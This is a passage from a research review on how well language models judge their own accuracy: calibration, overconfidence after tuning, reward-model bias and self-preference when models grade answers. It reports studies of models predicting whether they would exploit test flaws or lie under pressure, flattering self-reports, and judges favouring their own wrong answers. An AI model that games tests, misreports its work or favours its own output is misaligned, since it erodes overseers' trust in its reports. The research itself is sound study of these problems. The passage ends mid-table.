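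Calibration can also improve without a model's estimates becoming more informative about individual tasks. The ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex fell from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints because its estimates moved closer to the low success rate, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both.

### Asking for bugs instead of confirmation

The bug-finding prompt gave the lowest ECE for all three models. One failed patch was meant to add a missing identifier to search results in Open Library, an online book catalogue. The agent with the ordinary prompt saw a neat one-line addition that matched the surrounding code and estimated an 85% chance that the patch was correct. The agent that looked for bugs traced what happened to the identifier later, noticed that another part of the program would still leave it out, and estimated 25%.

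A prompt that asks a model to look for bugs might lower all of its confidence estimates. When most attempts fail, this would improve calibration even if the model found no real faults. To test this, the researchers compared how much the prompt lowered estimates for successful and failed attempts. If the model found real faults, its estimates should drop more for the failures.

| Model | Drop for successful attempts | Drop for failed attempts | p-value of the difference |
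|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates by about the same amount for successful and failed attempts. A statistical correction to its ordinary estimates reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt, so the search for bugs did not improve this model's calibration beyond what the correction could achieve. For Gemini and Claude, the drop was two to four times as large for failed attempts as for successful ones, as expected if the agents had found real bugs. However, neither result is statistically significant, and the AUROC intervals for the bug-finding estimates are as wide as the others (0.43 to 0.70 for Gemini and 0.51 to 0.76 for Claude).

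The bug search also cost more, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23. A user who only wants better-calibrated averages can get them for less money from a record of past results. The extra expense makes sense only if the search identifies the failures, and 100 tasks were too few to establish that.

### Predicting success from an agent's internal activity

The estimates above depend on what an agent writes about the work. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, instead used the activations inside the network. They studied three small open coding models, with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks of at most ten turns. The agents gave commands to an operating system, queried databases or wrote short Python functions, and they received the result of each turn before starting the next.

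Their more successful method is a probe. It averages the activations from the end of each action over the whole attempt and compresses the result to 64 numbers, from which a simple statistical model predicts success. A second method measures how much the activations change from one step to the next. The researchers compared both with two methods that use only the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote. One uses the overall level of these probabilities, and the other uses how they change over the attempt. The researchers trained all four methods on attempts with known outcomes, then used them to predict the outcomes of other attempts.

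| Method | Average AUROC | Range over nine combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Overall token probability | 0.55 | 0.45–0.70 |
| Development of token probabilities | 0.70 | 0.58–0.80 |
| Change in activations between steps | 0.70 | 0.62–0.79 |
| Probe on activations at each action | 0.76 | 0.65–0.84 |

The probe had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine combinations. Measuring change in activations was no better on average than following the token probabilities, so only the probe's results support looking inside the network. Mammen and colleagues note that the probe adds almost no computation while the agent is working, because the model computes the activations anyway.

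The probe's average of 0.76 is higher than any AUROC in the SWE-bench Pro study, but the two studies are not comparable. The probes were trained on hundreds of attempts at the same kind of task, while the agents that judged patches had only a prompt. A probe can also score well by recognising easy tasks, without detecting that a particular attempt has gone wrong. And a ten-turn database query is a much smaller job than a change to four files in a large program, so it is unclear whether probes would find the same signal in longer tasks, where people most need a warning.

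## Why training makes models overconfident in their own answers

Hard questions account for part of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and noise in the model's estimates can produce that part without any bias. Training adds to the gap, and the clearest evidence comes from testing the same model on the same questions before and after instruction tuning.

### Base and tuned versions of the same model

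Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made this comparison for six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. They took the token probabilities of the answer letters as confidence. To separate the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, they gave the tuned models the questions both as plain text, as for a base model, and as chat messages. The table gives the ECE in each case.

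| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, instruction tuning raised ECE by 0.131 and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and 1.1 with the chat format. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.42, which is the ECE it would have if it were certain of every answer.

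(The paper describes scoring the probabilities of all four options, which can hide miscalibration. But Gemma 3 4B's Brier score, also 0.42, would be impossible on that basis, so the figures probably cover only the chosen option.)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect good calibration from base models. Developers train these models by minimising the log score, a proper scoring rule, on the text that follows. Suppose a model gives a group of continuations 90% of the probability, but they occur only 70% of the time. Scaling their probabilities down would improve the score, so training tends to remove the error. The argument establishes only a weak form of calibration, in which probabilities match frequencies on average across the texts above one probability cut-off. It also concerns which text comes next, and the text that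 usually comes next may be false.

A calibrated base model can still produce many falsehoods. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, a base model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Its confidence in each date would be below 0.3%, which is accurate, but the date it wrote would almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result, which implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

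An assistant that replies "I don't know" to some questions no longer matches the training text, so tuning should change some token probabilities. But this change can't explain the results on MMLU, where every question has a correct answer among its four lettered options.

Base models are also well calibrated only in their token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models each answer option in turn and asked for their confidence in it as a percentage. The base models' ECE was 0.39 on average, and the tuned models' was 0.61 in the chat format. Tuning therefore worsened the calibration of stated confidence, which was already poor.

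### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, blame part of the problem on how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Guessing has the higher average score however unsure the model is, because at least one answer has some chance of being right.

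A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%. The table gives the expected score from answering. "I don't know" always scores 0.

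| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1-point penalty | 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version by the same four researchers published in *Nature*, reports results for two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini was therefore more accurate, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt stated that only right answers would count and told the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, with 21.8% right compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

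The researchers also reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that test may favour guessing, because its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to an unhelpful reply but 5 or 6 to a fair reply containing factual errors.

One experiment tested how grading might discourage improvements. Four leading models answered each question twice and declined to answer if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors for all four models but also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would reject the one that made fewer errors.

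This evidence supports the claim that common tests reward guessing, but the link from there to overconfidence is less certain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, but they did not compare versions of a model trained under different grading. Such grading also explains why a model guesses instead of declining to answer better than it explains why the model states high confidence, since a model could guess and say it was only 20% sure without losing any points.

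The *Nature* article contains more direct evidence of overconfidence. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the grading rules, which were equivalent to penalties of three and nine points. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A model that could estimate its own chances of being right would have declined whenever it expected to lose points.

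### Reward models that favour high numbers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, called the reward model, scores the language model's replies. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident replies, the language model can raise its reward by sounding confident.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour replies that state high confidence. They took pairs of replies in which one was known to be better, and added a line with a random confidence score, such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2", to each reply. When they compared two copies of the same reply with different scores, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even if the reply was the worse one of its original pair. The reward models also chose the worse reply over the better one much more often when the worse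 reply had a high score and the better reply had a low one.

The researchers note that the data used to train reward models rarely includes answers that state a confidence level. A reward model therefore has little opportunity to learn to penalize high stated confidence in a wrong answer.

To test whether this bias makes language models overconfident, Leng and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B against an ordinary reward model. One version was trained with normal prompts. For the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also included a request for a confidence score. The table shows results for questions the models answered without written reasoning.

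| Llama 3 8B | ECE, common-sense questions | AUROC, common-sense questions | ECE, questions about misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| After it, normal prompts | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| After it, some prompts asking for confidence | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

In the paper's own figures for Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons after ordinary reinforcement learning, often because accuracy rose, although the paper states that this training worsened calibration. With prompts asking for confidence, ECE ended above its starting level in 9 of 12 comparisons, and AUROC was often close to 0.50. This is what one would expect if the reward model's bias mattered mainly when there were confidence scores to reward.

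The bias also can't be the only cause, because the model was overconfident before any reinforcement learning, when it had only been tuned on example replies. On school mathematics without written reasoning, it got 12% of answers right and had an ECE of 0.86, which implies an average confidence of about 98%.

### Probability concentrated on one answer

Training on preferences can also make a model overconfident even when the reward doesn't favour confident wording. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these match their true chances of being right. Training the model to predict text keeps the probabilities near those values. But if right answers earn a higher reward, the model gets the most reward by always choosing A. Its probability for A moves towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. If the model already picked its most likely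 answer, its accuracy stays the same, while ECE rises from 0 towards 0.40.

Xiao and colleagues, in a 2025 paper cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, call this effect "preference collapse" and treat it as a cause of miscalibration. Preference collapse is consistent with the near-certainty of the tuned Gemma 3 4B. It would also explain why adjusting the temperature largely corrected the answer probabilities of the model trained with human feedback in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

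The comparison of six base and tuned models can't confirm this explanation because it covers only the first and last versions of each model. Developers tune models in several stages, and any of them could have caused the overconfidence.

### The same answer from the assistant and from the user

Models also express more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. In one version of their experiment, the user asks an MMLU question, the assistant's turn contains an answer such as "B", and the user then asks how confident the model is in that answer. In the other, a single user message contains the question, the same answer and the request for confidence.

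The researchers did this for all four options of every question, so the "assistant's answer" was often one the model would not have chosen. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to equally spaced values from 0 to 1. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's part.

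| Method | Average of six open models | Lowest and highest | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.0 and 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 and 35.4 | 11.2 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 2.5 and 46.1 | 22.2 |

Every model was more confident in the assistant's answers with every method, but the size of the effect varied greatly. For Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the open models, it was 11 points with P(True) but less than 3 with the other two methods. In further tests with school mathematics, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options, the average difference was between 8 and 20 points.

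Exactly one option per question is right, so a consistent model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The total ranged from 135% to 243% for the user's answers, depending on the method, and from 198% to 315% for the assistant's. So the models were overconfident about both, and more so about answers that seemed to be their own.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models implicitly trust their own answers because they would have given a different one if it had seemed more likely.

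In ordinary use, some of that trust might be reasonable. An answer normally appears in the assistant's part because the model gave it the highest probability, and such answers are right more often than options picked at random. The experiment places every option there equally often, so the extra confidence is unjustified because an option's placement is no evidence that it is correct.

The two versions differ in more than the position of the answer. The percentage and phrase prompts ask about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, and one version is a conversation while the other is a single message. So the results show that the framing as a whole matters, but not how much each part contributes.

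### Presenting the answer as the user's

The experiment suggests that researchers or the software running the model can reduce overconfidence by copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking for its confidence there. This requires no retraining or access to the model's internals. The table compares the average ECE for the six open models.

| Method | Base model | Tuned, assistant's answer | Tuned, user's answer |
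|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Calibration improved with all three methods when the answer was presented as the user's. With phrases, the tuned models did better than the base models. With P(True), their ECE was still about twice that of the base models, and with percentages their calibration remained very poor.

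These figures may overstate the practical benefit. Only a quarter of the answers in the test were right, and the models were far too confident in them, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved ECE. A model that gave every option 25% would have had a perfect ECE of 0. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the remedy helps models tell right answers from wrong ones or only lowers their confidence in both. It could also lower confidence too much on easy questions, where models are often already underconfident.

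Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues add that the remedy doesn't address the cause, because it doesn't change the network. They tested it only on questions with checkable answers, and mostly on open models.

### A better signal inside the network

Probes of a model's activations can predict whether its answers are right better than its stated confidence can, so at least some of the model's information about its own accuracy survives tuning. If tuning had destroyed that information, no change of prompt could bring it back. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect the surviving information.

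They studied base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each question, they measured the share of 50 attempts that a model got right. They fitted one probe to predict that share from the activations just before the model began its answer. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

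Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving the activations along that direction raises the probe's prediction. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5 7B, the similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions was below 0.04 in every layer. Moving the activations to raise the predicted chance of being right would therefore barely change the predicted confidence.

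In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular, so the result shows that the two signals are nearly unrelated, not that they conflict. To check for a connection they might have missed, Miao and Ungar compared sets of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets. When they removed the ten confidence directions from the activations, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power.

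The relationship depends on the method and the prompt. When the researchers instead took the difference between average activations for high and low values, the similarity reached 0.26 if the model only had to rate its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 if it also had to solve the problem. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect", but the name may be misleading. The combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they describe reading the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Asking for both tasks could be enough to cause the effect.

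Miao and Ungar then used the two signals together. They gave the model the same questions with instructions ranging from extreme caution to none, and found a direction in its activations that controlled stated confidence. Adding this direction raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. For Mistral 7B on mathematics problems, average confidence was 23% with the strongest subtraction and 99% with the strongest addition.

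For each new problem, the researchers used the accuracy probe to estimate the chance of success, then chose the push that would bring stated confidence to that level on average. This greatly reduced the ECE on mathematics problems.

| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

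Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the knowledge they need for good calibration but fail to use it when stating their confidence. Steering is weaker evidence for this than the table suggests. The probe learned to predict accuracy from activations using an answer key, and steering made the model repeat the probe's estimate, which a user with access to the probe could read directly. The probe might also have learned mainly which problems look hard.

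The calibration results come from small base models, so they can't explain what tuning changes. But the researchers found that confidence directions taken from base models also moved the stated confidence of the tuned versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest downward push lowered it from 88% to 11%. The mechanism that sets stated confidence therefore seems to survive tuning at least partly, even though tuning makes that confidence much higher.

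### What models report about their own behaviour

A model might base its confidence on a general idea of what AI systems can do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found evidence of this in a broader kind of self-assessment, where models predict their own behaviour. They asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would, for example, abandon a right answer when a user objected, exploit a flaw in a test or lie under pressure. They then compared the predictions with measured behaviour in nine sets of tests.

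The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across the situations in each test. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 means the predictions did not help identify which situations produced the behaviour more often.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
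| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. A model's predictions correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar think that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

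Asking a model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, clearly made its predictions more flattering. The predicted rates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower, and the predictions for a test of ability were higher. Ownership bias runs in the same direction, although the two studies measured different things.

Of the tests, the ability test also offered the least to learn about any particular model. Mostly the same subjects were hard for all the models, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. Someone who knew what is generally difficult for AI systems could therefore predict nearly as well which subjects a given model does well in, but could not tell from that which of its individual answers were wrong.

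Larger models did not clearly do better. On four of the tests, the correlation for the leading models' answers about themselves was only 0.02 higher than for the smaller models' (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour covered by the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

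## Choosing between one's own answer and another's

Suppose two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and the user asks one of them which answer is right. Even if that model is perfectly calibrated and 80% confident in its answer, 80% is no longer the right probability once the other model has disagreed. The 80% is its accuracy across all the answers it gives with that confidence, including many that any competent rival would have agreed with.

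### What a disagreement does to confidence

Let a be the probability that the model is right and b the probability that its rival is right. If they make their mistakes independently, only the model is right with probability a(1 − b), and only the rival is right with probability (1 − a)b. On a two-option question, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, so the model's chance of being right is:

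a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

For two models that are each right 80% of the time, this is 0.16 / 0.32, or 50%. If the other model is right 90% of the time instead, it is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%.

| How often the rival is right | Chance that the 80% model is right when they agree | Chance that it is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 73% |
| 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 31% |

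The model was calibrated across all questions. Two equally good models agree on 68% of questions, where they are right 94% of the time, and disagree on the other 32%, where each is right half the time. Each is therefore right 80% of the time overall. But a model that still reports 80% confidence when the two disagree is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and those are the cases where it is asked to choose between its own answer and the other model's.

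Real models learn from similar text, so their mistakes overlap. This doesn't change the chance that either of two equally accurate models is right in a dispute, because each is still right alone equally often. When one model is weaker, overlap lowers its chance. For example, if the 80% and 90% models are both right on 78% of questions instead of 72%, the weaker one is right alone on only 2% and the stronger one on 12%. The weaker model's chance of being right in a dispute then falls from 31% to 14%.

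When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and never give the same wrong answer. When they disagree, each would be right 44% of the time, and neither would be right in the remaining 11% of cases.

These figures are for a judge that knows only how reliable each model is. A judge can also read the two answers, and may find a flaw in one that shows which to choose. How much it can improve on these figures depends on how well it can check answers, including its own.

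### Checking with the knowledge that produced the answer

Checking is sometimes much easier than answering. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes a search, while confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. But checking whether Sydney is the capital of Australia requires the same fact as naming the capital. A model that wrongly answered "Sydney" lacked that fact, so it may repeat the mistake when it judges the answer.

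Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models were better at choosing among their own answers than at answering. They had each model answer a question several times and then choose the best of its answers. They used the score of a randomly picked answer to measure how well the model answered, and the score of the model's choice to measure how well it judged its answers. The tests covered school mathematics, trivia, common misconceptions and following instructions.

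In 54 of 56 tests, models' choices between answers were not significantly better than random picks. Llama 2 70B did slightly better than random on trivia, scoring 56% rather than 53%, but Llama 2 7B did worse, scoring 20% rather than 37%.

The experiment left little room for improvement, because choosing between answers could change the score only on questions where the model's answers differed in quality. Many small gains would also fail a significance test, and the strongest model tested, GPT-4 Turbo, is now old. The result is best read as evidence against assuming that a model can improve its answers just by reviewing them. Jiang and colleagues exclude outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, which gives the model new information.

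Later work found that models that answer better also judge better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used 11 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o, on mathematics problems (MATH500), factual questions (MMLU) and short Python programs (MBPP+). It could choose either answer or call a tie, and it saw each pair in both orders because a judge may favour an answer for its position.

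The researchers measured accuracy at judging using only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. The correlation between accuracy at answering and accuracy at judging was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code.

That correlation overstates how well models check answers. When exactly one answer is correct, a strong model has usually given it, so the model can score well by always choosing its own answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B picked the correct answer in 92% of its disagreements with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it chose its own wrong answer every time GPT-3.5 Turbo was right.

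### Deserved and undeserved preference

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to choose its own response, is deserved when that response is the better one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as the rate at which a judge chooses its own response minus the rate at which that response is really the better one. They split it into two parts:

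Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge's own response is better. Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is how often the judge chooses its own response in those pairs, and illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is how often it does so when the rival's response is better. The judge gives itself too much credit when it chooses its own worse response, and too little when it rejects its own better one.

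Suppose a judge's own response is better than a rival's in 70% of pairs. The judge chooses its own response in 95% of those pairs, and in 60% of the pairs where the rival's is better. The bias is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.145, which is the difference between the 84.5% of pairs where the judge chooses its own response and the 70% where that response is better.

The two terms can cancel. If the same judge chose its own response in only 80% of the pairs where that response was better and in 47% of those where it was worse, its bias would be almost zero despite its errors in both groups. Researchers therefore focus on ILSP, the rate of harmful self-preference.

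A high ILSP can come from favouritism or from an inability to tell the two responses apart. A judge that chose at random would pick its own response in half of the cases where that response was worse, giving an ILSP of 0.5 without any preference for itself.

### Strong judges and their own mistakes

Chen and colleagues found that when strong models prefer their own answers, they are usually right to. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer over a rival's and only one of the two was correct, it was right 97% of the time on mathematics, 84% on facts and 85% on code. The rate of harmful choices was still high. The table gives results for mathematics, averaged over the seven rivals.

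| Judge | Accuracy at judging | Share of choices of its own answer that were correct | Rate of choosing its own answer when only the rival was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 52% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 71% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 97% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91% | 98% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92% | 97% | 86% |

Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer in 86% of the cases where only the rival answer was right, compared with 74% for facts and 63% for code. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to choose their own answer when it is wrong. Llama 3.3 70B is an exception on mathematics. It was nearly as accurate as the large Qwen models but chose its own wrong answers about as rarely as the smallest Llama.

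Differences in accuracy between the models explain part of the 86%. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right at least 98.8% of the time against Mistral 7B, a much weaker model. A judge that knew these odds but could not tell which solution was sound would do best to choose its own every time, even though it would occasionally be wrong. Qwen chose its own answer in 100% of the few pairs where only Mistral 7B was correct. The rate was also 100% against four other models, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small.

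The average also gives every rival equal weight, even those that beat Qwen on only a handful of problems. A user who relied on Qwen's verdicts would have encountered few harmful choices in total, but whenever Qwen was wrong and a weak model was right, the verdict would not have revealed the error.

### Another model's mistake in place of the judge's own

Roytburg and colleagues tested how much of this apparent favouritism depends on the judge having written the response. They repeated the experiments of four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', and added a comparison. They took the pairs in which the judge's response was wrong and the rival's was right, and measured the probability that the judge would choose its own response. They then replaced that response with a different model's wrong response to the same question, and measured the probability that the judge would choose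 the replacement. This removed the judge's own response from the comparison while keeping the question equally hard.

The remaining self-preference is how much more often the judge votes for its own mistake than for another model's mistake. If the two rates are equal, authorship does not explain the votes. The table gives some results. For news summaries and instruction following, "wrong" means that outside models considered the response worse.

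| Judge and task | Vote for its own wrong response | Vote for another model's wrong response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | 34% | +20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 33% | 38% | −5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, facts | 65% | 42% | +23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 30% | 29% | +1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 44% | 21% | +23 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47% | 70% | −23 |

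(Qwen2.5-72B starts at 54% here and not at 86%, probably because Roytburg and colleagues averaged vote probabilities over examples, while Chen and colleagues averaged verdicts over rivals.)

For many judges, most of the measured effect disappeared. The average reduction was 99% on mathematics and 89% on code. It was smaller on open-ended tasks, at 79% for following instructions and 68% for truthfulness. Several large models still clearly preferred their own wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B did so on mathematics, facts and code, although the mathematics result is based on only 20 wrong answers.

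Roytburg and colleagues summarize their result with the figure 89.6%, but they use it inconsistently. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference that the judges' general uncertainty explains, and in the conclusion they put the remainder at 10.4%. In the abstract, they write that only 51% of examples in earlier findings stay significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". That wording seems to apply the figure to the self-preference that remained significant, which would nearly reverse its meaning.

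The detailed results support the introduction. Without the news summaries, the average reduction over the 50 combinations of judge and task is 89.6%. This average includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge preferred another model's mistake to its own. Counting each of those as 100% would lower the average to about 85%, which would still mean that most of the effect disappears.

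The substitute may not be a fair match, because a judge may reject the other model's wrong answer for being less plausible than its own. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test for mathematics, facts and code, using only substitutes that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. On average over the three tasks, the excess for the judge's own version was 8 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. These models preferred something about their own way of presenting the answer, not only the answer itself.

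The control also affects which remedy to choose, although a wrong verdict harms the user equally whatever its cause. If a judge votes for its own mistake because it can't follow the mathematics, hiding who wrote the solution won't help, and neither will switching to a rival judge of the same ability, but a judge that is better at mathematics might.

### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

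The judges in these experiments gave their verdicts without writing anything first. When Chen and colleagues let the judge reason step by step, it made harmful choices less often. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with their own control and found the benefit inconsistent. The table compares the two papers' results for mathematics. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often the judge voted for its own mistake than for another model's.

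| Judge | Harmful choices, no reasoning (Chen) | Harmful choices, with reasoning (Chen) | Excess for own mistake, no reasoning (Roytburg) | Excess for own mistake, with reasoning (Roytburg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 23% | −5 | −7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34% | 21% | −4 | +4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 19% | +9 | +19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 27% | −3 | +18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71% | 56% | +12 | +8 |

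Both results could be right if reasoning helps a judge find mistakes in general, which would reduce harmful choices, but helps it less with its own mistakes than with another model's. But the two papers also disagree about the rate of harmful choices itself. In Roytburg and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-14B voted for its own mistakes more often with reasoning (46%) than without (36%), while Chen and colleagues found a large drop with reasoning.

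Outside mathematics, the evidence in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is more favourable to reasoning than the paper's discussion suggests. Roytburg and colleagues describe a rise in self-preference with reasoning on factual questions. The uncorrected rate did rise for four of the five judges, but its excess over the rate for other models' mistakes fell for all five. Across the three subjects, this excess fell in 11 of 15 cases. The comparison is rough because the two conditions used very different numbers of examples, such as 29 wrong answers without reasoning and 148 with it for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

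Chen and colleagues also tested models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, and these made the fewest harmful choices. The one built on Qwen2.5-32B had a harmful-choice rate of 35% on mathematics. However, these models wrote their own answers, so they were judging different mistakes from the other models.

In Chen and colleagues' results, reasoning helped less with facts than with mathematics and code. For Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the harmful rate on factual questions only from 48% to 41%. This makes sense because a judge may notice a mistake in a multiplication by redoing it, but can't work out the name of a capital city it never learned.

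### Comparisons without an answer key

Most writing and advice can't be checked against a list of correct answers. *Beyond the Surface*, a 2025 paper whose experiments Roytburg and colleagues repeated, instead has three models that take no other part in the test each choose the better response, and treats the majority verdict as the "gold" judgement. A judge shows self-preference if it favours its own responses more than the gold judgements do.

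This method removes the outside models' preference for their own work but not any preferences that all models share. In Roytburg and colleagues' replication, the three outside models agreed moderately well with one another, with agreement beyond chance between 0.60 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect. Some of what looks like self-preference on open-ended tasks may therefore be error in the gold judgements.

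In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (September 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't appear to favour itself merely because it writes well.

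All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Average place from all eight judges | Places gained from its own judge | Rivals ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9 | 0.97 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.4 | 2.22 | 94% |
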